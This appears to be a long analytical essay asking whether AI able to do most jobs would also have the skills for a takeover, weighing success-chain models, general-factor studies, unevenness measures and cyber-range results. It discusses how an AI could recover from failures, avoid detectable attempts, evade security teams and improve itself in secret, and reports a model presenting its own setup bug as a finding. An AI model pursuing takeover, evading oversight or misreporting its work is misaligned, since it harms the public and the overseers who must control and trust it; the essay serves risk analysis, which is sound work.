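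Many workers also face rivals. In the same survey, 79 percent of penetration testers described their job as highly or extremely competitive, and trial lawyers and football coaches work against opponents who are trying to beat them. But rules limit what these rivals can do, and the loser can usually compete again soon. Governments resisting a takeover would have armies, police and control over the electricity supply, and their resistance wouldn't end at a set point, as a game or trial does.

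Human defenders would also have AI of their own. Carlsmith warns that an AI can far outperform the best individual workers without outperforming the best organizations equipped with the best technology, including AI on the human side. A hacker better than any single defender may still lose to a large security team.

Bostrom imagines a "wise singleton", an agent that is patient, careful about existential risks, internally coordinated and without opponents. He asks what abilities it would need to take over much of the accessible universe in the long run. According to *Superintelligence 8*, human intelligence would be enough. If so, opponents are the main obstacle to a takeover by an agent with human-level skill, and an AI's record at jobs where nobody tries to stop it is poor evidence of how it would cope with opponents.

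An AI could also create opponents by doing a lawful job too well. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one commenter worried about a trading AI that gathered a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would permanently close the stock markets before letting one actor dominate them that much. This seems too confident, since a government might hesitate to close markets that its citizens' pensions depend on. But the second commenter is right that people tolerate successful traders partly because those traders aren't successful enough to threaten them.

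Mistakes can be serious in ordinary jobs too. When O*NET asked penetration testers about mistakes that aren't easy to correct, 63 percent said the result would usually be very or extremely serious. But an employer often has backups, insurance and other staff, and a worker who makes a serious mistake usually gets a chance to help repair it.

People who discovered an AI trying to seize power would probably shut it down if they could. Carlsmith expects a serious incident to also lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements, and possibly worldwide bans on some kinds of automated system. He compares this to nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back partly because of a few well-known accidents. One AI's failed attempt could therefore make it harder for later AIs to seize power.

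### Thirty steps without a failure

Suppose that a takeover requires thirty independent steps, that an AI has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at each one, and that any failure ends the attempt. The chance that all thirty succeed is 0.95^30, or about 21 percent. If the AI's chance at each step is 99 percent, the overall chance rises to about 74 percent. For an even chance of taking over, the AI would need to succeed at each step about 97.7 percent of the time.

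A worker who gets 95 percent of her tasks right may be an excellent employee, because someone can redo the other 5 percent. An AI with the same success rate would probably fail at this hypothetical takeover, so it could meet the professional standard in all four skills without being able to combine them into a successful plan.

The result depends heavily on the number of steps, which is invented. If each step is 95 percent reliable, the chance of success is about 60 percent with ten steps and less than 1 percent with a hundred. Nobody knows how many steps a takeover would have, or even what should count as a step.

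The assumption that any failure ends the attempt is even more important. The same calculation would imply that hardly anyone can build a house, since a house takes thousands of steps and builders often get some of them wrong. Builders succeed because they notice mistakes, such as a crooked wall, and fix them. An AI could also notice a failure and try again, unless the failure had led people to stop it.

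Let *p* be the chance that one try at a step succeeds, and let *f* be the share of failures that end the whole attempt. After any other failure, the AI tries the step again, as often as necessary. The chance that it eventually completes the step is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*), and raising this to the thirtieth power gives the chance of completing all thirty steps.

| Share of failures that end the attempt | Chance of success at 95% per try | Chance of success at 99% per try |
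|---|---|---|
| All | 21% | 74% |
| Half | 46% | 86% |
| One in ten | 85% | 97% |

An AI that succeeds only 95 percent of the time but recovers from nine in ten failures does better than one that succeeds 99 percent of the time and can't recover from any. So the ability to recover from mistakes may be worth more to an AI than avoiding most of them. An AI that could do most jobs would probably have learned some of this ability, because long projects are hard to finish without it.

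Failures at different steps may also share a cause. If one weakness, such as a poor understanding of politics, caused most of the failures, the AI would tend to fail at several steps or at none. The chance that all thirty succeed would then be higher than 21 percent, even without second tries, though it could not exceed 95 percent, the chance of success at a single step.

It is harder to say how many failures would be fatal. Karnofsky compares AI systems planning a takeover to people preparing for a revolution, who mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait until they can act together. In his scenario, a few AI systems cause trouble along the way, but people keep using AI. Carlsmith adds that more capable systems should be better at predicting which attempts people would detect, so they might make fewer of those attempts.

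These replies work best for the early steps. If an AI fails to steal some money, people may mistake it for an ordinary criminal, or switch off one copy and leave the rest running. Once AI systems openly seize something important, people know they are facing a takeover attempt, and a failure is much more likely to end it. An AI could therefore recover from many mistakes while preparing but from few after acting openly, and ordinary jobs give it more practice at work where mistakes can be recovered from.

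### Soldiers, spies and criminals

A defender of the jobs premise can reply that people are paid for the unforgiving kind too. Military officers plan against enemies who are trying to kill them. Intelligence officers spend years under false names and win over officials with strong reasons to refuse. Criminals break into networks and hide from the police. If AI could do *all* of these jobs as well as people do, it would have almost every skill in the table.

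This is the best defense of the premise, and it answers the complaint that nobody earns a living by secrecy or by fighting determined opponents. But these workers don't succeed on their own. A spy has a government that trains her, pays her and may trade a prisoner to get her back, and an officer has an army. Criminals have less support, but most want money, not control of a country, and a fraudster can fail to fool thousands of people and still get rich from a handful. Revolutionaries come closest to doing the whole task, but even the successful ones usually took over only one country, with help from many of its people.

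These jobs are also a tiny part of the economy, so an AI could do most work without being able to do them, and its developer might deliberately leave them out of its training. Military and intelligence agencies have an incentive to train AI for these jobs, so some systems may get this training even if the ones that do office work don't.

The defender can answer that an AI wouldn't need separate training for each skill. A locksmith has most of the skills of a burglar, and a penetration tester who turned to crime would not have to start again. General skill probably does carry over for the technical part of hacking, since a computer responds to an input the same way whether or not its owner gave permission. It is less likely to carry over for secrecy and strategy, because opponents change their behavior when they suspect an attack, and someone who has only worked with cooperative people has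 had little chance to learn how to respond.

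## Test whether skills reach human level together

The economy gets its work done because different people learn different jobs. An accountant is no closer to being a surgeon after twenty years of accounting. The joint-arrival premise implies that AI, unlike human workers, will become good at different jobs together, and will have the four takeover skills at about the time it can do most work.

### Why AI skills might arrive together

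A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that this text records the results of many kinds of human thinking, such as political argument, mathematics and the recall of historical facts. A model that gets better at predicting all of it therefore gets better at imitating many skills at once. Developers have found that prediction improves smoothly when they add text, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in the right proportions. They don't need separate breakthroughs for bookkeeping and hacking, because the internet is full of writing about both. The skills end up in the same system because the leading companies sell one general model for most desk work.

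AI might also become able to learn a job as people do, from instructions and practice. Such an AI could lack the four skills when it first became able to do most jobs and learn them soon afterwards. This would be an excellent reason to expect the four skills to reach human level at about the same time as the rest, but only if the AI had learned its other skills in the same way. If its developer had instead trained it on one job after another, with thousands of examples of each, its success at those jobs would be little evidence of how well it could do a job the developer left out.

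The economist Robin Hanson expects AI to gain competence piece by piece. He sees "intelligence" as just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which a mind achieves by having many useful parts, each of which took work to get right. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings. He thinks AI researchers miss this if they claim that they can already reproduce an insect's core functions.

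If Hanson is right, an AI could have all the parts it needs for bookkeeping and teaching but lack some it needs for hacking. He has used this view mainly to argue that no single project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, and he finds it plausible that machines will eventually do nearly every mental task better than people. His view therefore bears more on the order in which AI gains these skills than on whether it gains them.

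Language models weaken the case that AI will gain skills slowly, a few at a time. Even if a mind has thousands of parts, training on most of the internet may produce many of them at once. Hanson's view seems more convincing for the last stretch before professional competence, when a model has to handle rare, messy situations that few people have written about.

### What a general factor is

Researchers have borrowed a method from psychology to test whether AI skills go together. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single underlying ability explained this. Psychologists describe such a pattern with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

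To look for a general factor in AI, researchers make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. They standardize each column by subtracting the test's average score and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Every test then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a test scored out of 100 doesn't outweigh one scored out of 10.

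Principal component analysis multiplies each of a model's standardized scores by a weight and adds the results. It chooses the weights, whose squares must sum to 1, so that the totals vary as much as possible across models. This total is the first component. Its share of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) shows how much of the difference between models a single number can capture. The second component does the same with the remaining variation.

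If every pair of *k* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component's share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*. For twelve tests, the share would be about 8 percent if they were unrelated and about 81 percent if every pair had a correlation of 0.79. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual share for human test-takers at 40 to 60 percent.

A closely related method, factor analysis, uses only the variation that the tests share. The two methods can give different percentages for the same scores.

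A large first component doesn't prove that one general ability exists. Krakauer mentions an old alternative from the psychologist Godfrey Thomson: tests correlate because each draws on many small abilities and the sets overlap. Suppose a mind has 100 independent parts and each task uses a random 60 of them. Any two tasks then share about 36 parts, so their correlation is about 36/60, or 0.6. The first component of twelve such tasks would account for about 63 percent of the variance, although no single part is general.

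So a general factor is compatible with Hanson's view. But in this example his view also favors joint arrival. If each job requires all 60 of its parts, an AI that lacks one of the 100 parts will fail at about 60 percent of jobs, so an AI that can do most jobs must have all 100. Having many separate parts is a problem for joint arrival mainly if hackers or strategists need parts that few other workers use.

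### How strongly AI skills go together

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the leaderboard published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as of July 6, 2026. Of its 548 entries, 96 had scores on all twelve of the study's tests. These 96 came from 89 models, because some models were listed more than once with different settings for how much they reason. Eight tests covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, finding information in long documents and following instructions. The other four imitated paid work, including professional assignments and command-line tasks.

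The first component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance. Its size was 9.53, on a scale where the average component is 1, and random data of the same shape would rarely produce one above 1.79. The second component's size was 0.91, which random data could easily produce. The four work tests did not form a separate factor, though they might have if jobs required an ability that exams don't measure.

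Zhu then predicted each work test from the other eleven. The average of the eleven explained 77 percent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 percent, which still left about a fifth unexplained. The three factors did better than the average with linear methods, which fit the scores best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The improvement suggests that one number misses some real differences between models. It doesn't suggest that paid work needs a special ability, because with linear methods the three factors also predicted the eight other tests better.

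Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found one dominant factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten tests. This only weakly confirms Zhu's result, because both studies used scores from the same company and probably several of the same tests.

Zhu cites other researchers who found more than one factor. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in the scores of 29 models, and Aviya Maimon and colleagues found eight in the scores of 60. Zhu observes that the number depends on the rule for deciding when a factor is large enough to count, as well as on the scores.

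The choice of tests matters more for whether skills reach human level together. None of Zhu's twelve tests was dedicated to hacking, persuasion or planning against an opponent. We can reasonably guess that hacking ability correlates with scores on the programming tests. Persuasion and strategy are less like any of the tested skills, so a general factor in these scores is weaker evidence about them.

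### What produces the general factor

Bigger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often a stand-in for model size. According to Zhu's summary, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts.

Newer models also tend to do better at nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true share may not have fallen. Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five tests, and the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent.

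Among children aged two to eighteen, for example, the taller ones know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Among children of the same age, the relationship is much weaker. The correlation across all ages therefore shows that height and vocabulary grow during the same years, but not that one ability underlies both.

Defenders of joint arrival can accept this, since they predict roughly that the skills will improve during the same years. If making models bigger improves every skill and developers keep doing it, the skills will keep improving together. But joint arrival then depends on how developers choose to train AI. If they put most of their effort into a few profitable skills, the others might fall behind.

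Krakauer suspects that something like this has begun. He collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and grouped the models into four periods by release date. The table shows the first component's share for four tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models with all four scores | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
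| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This helps a great deal with hard mathematics but much less with recalling facts, so scores on the two would plausibly diverge.

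But four models are far too few to establish this, as Krakauer acknowledges. A single unusual model could cause much of the fall. The tests may also have become too easy. Once nearly every model answers nearly every arithmetic question correctly, the remaining differences are largely luck, which doesn't correlate across tests. When Krakauer analyzed the models from all periods together, the share stayed above 90 percent throughout and ended at 93 percent. Zhu's 79.4 percent comes from a much larger and more recent set of models, tested after reasoning models had become common. That figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the general factor is disappearing.

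After removing the first component from the scores on five tests, Krakauer found that most pairs of tests had negative correlations, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialized abilities beneath the general one, but the calculation would give almost the same average without them. When the five tests have nearly equal weights, as they did here, each model's remaining scores add up to about zero, so a model that is above zero on one test has to be below zero on others. If the remaining scores vary by the same amount on each test, their average correlation must be about −0.25.

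The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and advanced science questions were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and programming. If this grouping is real, some skills reach human level at about the same time. Hacking and AI research might do so because both rely on programming, while persuasion might reach it earlier or later.

### How workers rate AI in different kinds of job

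Most of these tests resemble exams more than jobs. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, instead asked experienced workers to judge AI on tasks from their own fields. They began with 6,648 tasks from O*NET and collected 12,078 specific examples. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example. The workers rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how they thought a manager would see it. A 7 meant the manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better.

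Sixty percent of the answers scored at least 7, about 50 percent scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9. A score of at least 8 is closest to the standard in the coverage premise, but Mertens and colleagues report results by job family only for scores of at least 7. The table includes the highest and lowest of their 22 families and those closest to the four takeover skills.

| Job family | Answers usable without edits | Related takeover skill |
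|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | AI research, hacking |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | Strategic planning |
| Management | 56.0% | Strategic planning |
| Sales | 62.6% | Persuasion |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | |

AI did a little worse than average in the job families that include research, hacking and planning, and a little better in sales. Task length may explain part of the difference. The computer and mathematical tasks took people about 20 hours on average, compared with 5 hours for installation, maintenance and repair.

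The differences are small compared with the speed of progress. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide" and contrast it with "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters one narrow group of tasks after another.

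Their results give a rough estimate of how many years apart the job families are. They assume in their statistical model that each year of progress adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of success, and the rise from 60 to 70 percent implies about 0.35 a year. On the same scale, legal work is 0.81 behind repair work, and computer work is 0.18 behind the average for all tasks. If every family improved at this pace, legal work would reach any given success rate a little over two years after repair work, and computer work would reach it about six months after the average task.

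Task length matters too, but less than one might expect. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. At that pace, AI would reach the same success rate on tasks ten times as long about nine months later. They contrast this with results from METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, which found that success on its software and research tasks fell much more steeply as tasks got longer. If takeover skills resemble METR's tasks more than they resemble ordinary office work, long-term planning could lag further behind.

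An estimate of months to a couple of years supports the idea that skills will reach human level together, but it covers only part of the economy's work. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to screen the O*NET tasks, and kept only those for which it estimated that AI would save at least 10 percent of the time. The remaining tasks all involved at least some text. The figure for installation, maintenance and repair therefore covers the parts of the job that someone can do in writing, not physical work such as repairing an elevator.

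Each example also had to include all the information the AI needed, and the researchers told the models to answer in no more than 700 words. These rules excluded work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with another person. Hackers have to respond to what a network does next, and negotiators to what the other side says. The study measured research, planning and persuasion mostly through tasks without this kind of interaction.

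The averages also hide differences within families. "Computer and mathematical" includes people who fix office computers and people who break into them, and AI could be good at one job and poor at the other. Averages of hundreds of tasks also tend to be closer together than individual tasks are. The four takeover skills are more like individual tasks than whole families, so their arrival dates could be further apart than the table suggests.

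### Strongly correlated skills can arrive years apart

Factor studies don't measure how far AI is from human level. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 on a hacking test and 60, 70 and 80 on an accounting test, and that professionals score 55 on both. The models' scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, even though all three models beat the accountants and none comes close to the hackers. Standardizing turns both sets of scores into −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so anyone analyzing them can no longer tell that the models are much better at accounting.

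Skills can be strongly correlated and still reach human level at different times. Height and vocabulary, for example, correlate strongly during childhood, but many people reach their full height in their mid-teens and go on learning words for decades.

Haznitrama and colleagues found large differences of this kind even though they also found a strong general factor. They adapted three psychological tests for AI: completing patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. They gave each test in text and in images. Across ten models, average scores on these tests had a 0.86 correlation with average scores on standard AI benchmarks. This correlation alone could make the new tests seem to add little.

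But the models' strengths were very different from people's. The best models matched or beat people on the text versions and did worse than people on many of the image versions. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 0.63 out of 1 on one image version of the box search and 0.99 after the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. People did worse with text on the pattern puzzles, solving only about 43 percent of them, compared with about 81 percent as images in an earlier study. The human samples in the new tests were tiny, with eleven people or fewer, and newer models may have closed some of the gaps. Even so, a strong general factor doesn't guarantee that a model reaches human level on two tests at once, even when both measure much the same ability.

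A factor study could help estimate when AI will reach human level at a skill if it also included professionals' scores on every test. Researchers could then see how far AI was from human level at each skill and how much general improvement would close the gap. Without those scores, even a first component that captured 99 percent of the variance would not rule out AI reaching human level at hacking ten years after accounting.

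### A simple model of joint arrival

A mathematical model can show what a general factor does and doesn't imply about joint arrival. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not forecasts. Suppose an AI's level at each skill is

√ρ · *G* + √(1 − ρ) · *e*.

*G* is the AI's general ability. Each skill has its own *e*, which is how much better or worse the AI is at that skill than expected from its general ability. *G* and every *e* are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In this formula, ρ is the correlation between any two skills across AI systems.

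An AI can do a job if its skill level is above some threshold *c*. To begin with, let the threshold be the same for every job. The share of jobs that an AI can do is then

*F* = Φ((√ρ · *G* − *c*) / √(1 − ρ)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. As *G* rises, the AI can do more jobs.

If an AI can do a share *F* of jobs, its chance of having any three typical skills is *F*³. That chance is 51 percent if the AI can do 80 percent of jobs and 97 percent if it can do 99 percent. For four skills, the chances are 41 and 96 percent.

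These chances don't depend on ρ. If we know that an AI can do 80 percent of jobs, we also know its general ability, so the correlation adds no further information. Arguing that such an AI probably also has the four skills because AI skills correlate strongly counts the general factor twice.

The correlation does affect how long AI takes to go from being able to do half of all jobs to almost all of them. The table shows how far *G* must rise for this, in standard deviations.

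| Correlation between skills (ρ) | Rise in *G* from 50% to 99% of jobs | Rise in *G* from 80% to 99% of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If *G* rose by one standard deviation a year, AI would take four years to go from being able to do 50 percent of jobs to 99 percent at a correlation of 0.25, but only about sixteen months at 0.75. This is the best case for the skills arriving together that a general factor can provide. AI might well lack one of the four skills when it first becomes able to do most jobs, but it would gain that skill soon after.

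Published correlations can't be converted into years this easily, because they depend on which models a researcher includes. Adding dozens of old, weak models would raise the correlation, since those models are bad at everything, but it wouldn't shorten the time between AI reaching human level at one skill and at another. It would also increase the standard deviation of *G*, so AI would take longer to improve by one standard deviation.

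Jobs also differ in difficulty. The next table shows the chance that an AI able to do 80 percent of typical jobs has a skill whose threshold is half a standard deviation below or above the usual level.

| Difficulty of the skill | Chance at ρ = 0.25 | Chance at ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation easier | 92% | 97% |
| Typical | 80% | 80% |
| Half a standard deviation harder | 60% | 44% |

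Difficulty matters more when the correlation is high, because the AI then has fewer surprising strengths and weaknesses and more reliably gains easy skills before hard ones. At a correlation of 0.75, the AI has about an 88 percent chance of having all four skills if each is half a standard deviation easier than usual, and about a 4 percent chance if each is half a standard deviation harder. A strong general factor can therefore make it *less* likely that an AI able to do most jobs could also take over.

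A higher correlation would, however, shorten the wait for the harder skills. *G* has to rise by about 0.6 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.75, compared with 1.0 at a correlation of 0.25, to make a skill half a standard deviation harder than usual as likely as a typical skill was before the rise.

The model also treats the four skills as unrelated once general ability is accounted for. Krakauer's clusters suggest this may be wrong. In the extreme case, where an AI has either all four skills or none, an AI that could do 80 percent of typical jobs would have an 80 percent chance of having all four, rather than 41 percent. Hacking and AI research might tend to arrive together because both depend on programming, but it is harder to see why persuasion would arrive with them.

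The four skills count as easy if the jobs AI can't do are mostly manual work, and as hard if those jobs mostly require long plans and dealing with opponents. Finding out which is true requires comparing AI with professionals at each skill, which correlations between tests don't do.

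## Find out which skills are ahead and which are behind

Today's AI systems lack some of the skills needed for manual work and for work that requires long plans or dealing with opponents. Researchers disagree about how long this will last.

### The reply from uneven profiles

Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI may keep getting better while remaining bad at important things. "Jaggedness" usually means that AI finds some tasks easy but fails at others that seem about equally hard to people. Toner mentions models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions correctly but struggled to say whether lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

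Toner accepts that AI may eventually beat people at most or all things. She objects to extrapolating a trend to its end point while ignoring what happens along the way, because the order in which AI gains abilities affects who has power in the meantime. She is also skeptical of the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do everything a human remote worker can do, since less complete systems may transform the world before it exists. Karnofsky's argument that AI able to do most jobs could also take over starts with almost exactly this kind of AI.

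*The shape of AGI*, a 2023 essay, goes further, predicting that AI will stay "incomparable" to humans long after it can do most tasks in most remote jobs better than the median worker. It argues that no single number measures ability even at one job, so an AI that does a job half as well as a person is probably better at some parts and much worse at others. GPT-4, for example, did better than the median student in many school exams but failed to recognize that it had lost at tic-tac-toe. Making a model bigger improves its performance on each part of a job by a different amount.

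Developers can fix failures like that one, and often have. The reply from uneven profiles depends only on new failures turning up as old ones disappear. Even if they do, the reply doesn't refute the joint-arrival premise, because an AI could be extremely uneven and still have all four takeover skills if its gaps are elsewhere.

### A number for unevenness

Morris and colleagues propose a "jaggedness index" to measure how uneven a model is. The first step is to turn the model's score on each task into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it beats or trails the human average:

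*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation.

Any z-score above 3 then becomes 3, and any below −3 becomes −3, so that one extreme result can't swamp the others. The index is the standard deviation of the z-scores:

*J* = √(((*z*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*z*ₙ − *m*)²) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of tasks and *m* is the average z-score. A model that is equally far above people at everything has an index of 0, and so does a model that is equally far below them.

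Morris and colleagues illustrate the index by comparing two Gemini models with people on a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. On the contest, people averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which gives a z-score of 1.99. On the puzzles, people averaged 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41 percent, which gives a z-score of −1.02. With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the z-scores, or 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, was better at both tasks and more even by this measure, with z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47 and an index of 0.91.

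Two tasks are far too few to show that. Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 14.25 out of 15 on the mathematics contest, so its score there could rise very little, and almost any large improvement on the puzzles would have lowered the index. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of about 0.47, because a perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and only 1.57 above it on the puzzles.

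Adding a third task could also reverse the trend. If both models did badly enough on it to get z-scores of −3, Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would be 2.05 and Gemini 3 Pro's would be 2.19, making the newer model the more uneven one. The comparison groups matter too, since people who enter mathematics contests are much better at mathematics than the average adult. Morris and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration of the method and leave measuring real models to later research.

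A single index also can't show whether a model is dangerous. A model that is superb at hacking but can't solve visual puzzles may have the same index as one with the opposite strengths. The list of z-scores behind the index is much more useful, provided it includes the skills needed for a takeover.

Morris and colleagues suggest that loss of control is arguably less likely with a very uneven AI than with a more even one. A very uneven AI may be a specialist that can't carry out a complex plan across many domains by itself, so it would still depend on people to make up for its weaknesses. The researchers call for studies to test this idea. They also warn that an AI with superhuman skill in one domain and little common sense could cause serious accidents.

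The suggestion is plausible if the AI is weak at something a takeover requires. Stealing from a bank, for instance, takes some understanding of computers, money and people, and an AI that understood only computers might be caught when it tried to spend what it stole. But being bad at drawing or lifting patients would hardly hinder it.

### Why some skills come first

Developers make the fastest progress on tasks that a computer can check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A program can quickly check thousands of answers in mathematics or programming, and Toner credits this for the rapid progress in both. Business strategy is harder to train this way because nobody can reliably tell today which strategy will turn out well in several years. Hacking should be relatively easy to train, since it is clear whether an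 intruder has gotten into a computer.

Automatic checking also helps an AI while it works. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes how an AI doing software engineering (SWE) can write tests for its software, run them, fix what fails and repeat. An occasional bad decision then does little harm. According to the post, AI does far worse at tasks where it can't check its own work, and only somewhat worse than that when its developer can't easily check the work either.

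The post's author tried this on projects that would take people years. On two large software projects that were easy to check, AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work. On an AI research task, it made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly because it was poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them. People had already optimized the starting point for the research task well, so it was harder to improve. Still, he thinks AI has quite bad "taste" and "judgment" in many domains, and that these are improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks.

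Data is another cause. Programmers can give a model an entire code base as text. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages grant money at her university, and who has to use several awkward websites, know which instructions are out of date, and stay on good terms with the people who can approve an exception. Little of this is written down in one place, and an AI that learned it for one university would have to start again at the next. An AI planning to take control of a ministry or an army would face the same problem, and it couldn't openly ask how things work.

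Long tasks with slow feedback are hard for similar reasons. A developer can let a model play a million games of chess but can't let it run a million companies for ten years each. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about biology, where progress may depend on real experiments that are slower, noisier or more expensive than tests on a computer.

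Toner adds opponents to the list. Unlike scientists who use AI, an enemy army wants it to make mistakes. Attackers can still trick many AI systems by hiding instructions in text the systems read. She thinks this weakness already holds back the use of AI agents. It would also give human defenders a way to fight an AI that was trying to take over.

The oldest explanation for uneven skills is that perception and movement are harder to automate than reasoning. Morris and colleagues cite the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that high-level reasoning took less computation than low-level perception. People find it easier to fold a towel than to prove a theorem, but the reverse has tended to be true for machines. If this continues, many of the last jobs AI learns will be manual ones, which supports the argument that AI able to do most jobs could take over.

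Even so, the line between physical and mental work isn't sharp. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds and repairs his own equipment. An experienced colleague could advise him over video, which would count as "cognitive" work, but Toner doubts an AI without decades of hands-on experience could do it well. AI might therefore be slower to master technology research than programming, even if every researcher worked from home.

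### Hacking is ahead, but hiding may not be

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

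By December, AISI had a much harder range called Zero Energy, which took five months to develop. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a company network with extra security controls and no weaknesses planted by its designers. The models started without login credentials and had to get administrative control of the research department's computers. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it could finish, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168.

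AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports. The result also supports OpenAI's decision to class GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI uses that label for a model that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

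This is strong evidence that AI has a professional hacker's technical skills, but much weaker evidence that it could do what an intruder in a takeover would have to do. The network had automatic protection but no human or AI security team to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features, and a setup mistake gave the models better access than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

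*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, suggests that evasion is a separate problem. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent on challenges in finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score was 52 percent, up from 51. No attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded in Irregular's tests. AISI's later result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because "hardened" can describe very different networks.

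Stealth is one of the takeover skills that few lawful jobs teach, and GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at it than the previous model. We can't infer from an average over one company's challenges how often the model would go unnoticed in a real network. But if it did so 52 percent of the time, and each attempt were independent, its chance of breaking into five networks in a row unnoticed would be about 4 percent.

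### AI research is uneven inside

Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The remaining work, almost three-quarters, still needed closer human involvement. Both figures come from Anthropic and cover only its own work, and the company may give AI the tasks that suit it best.

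The remaining work may be the hardest part. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress, including planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for changes, but it had already given AI one simpler task, making basic charts.

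In one trial, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It allowed them too few tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A human assistant might make the same mistake, but a supervisor would probably catch it. An AI trying to improve itself in secret would have no human supervisor, and could waste a lot of stolen computing power pursuing a bug it had mistaken for a discovery.

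### Persuasion and running a business

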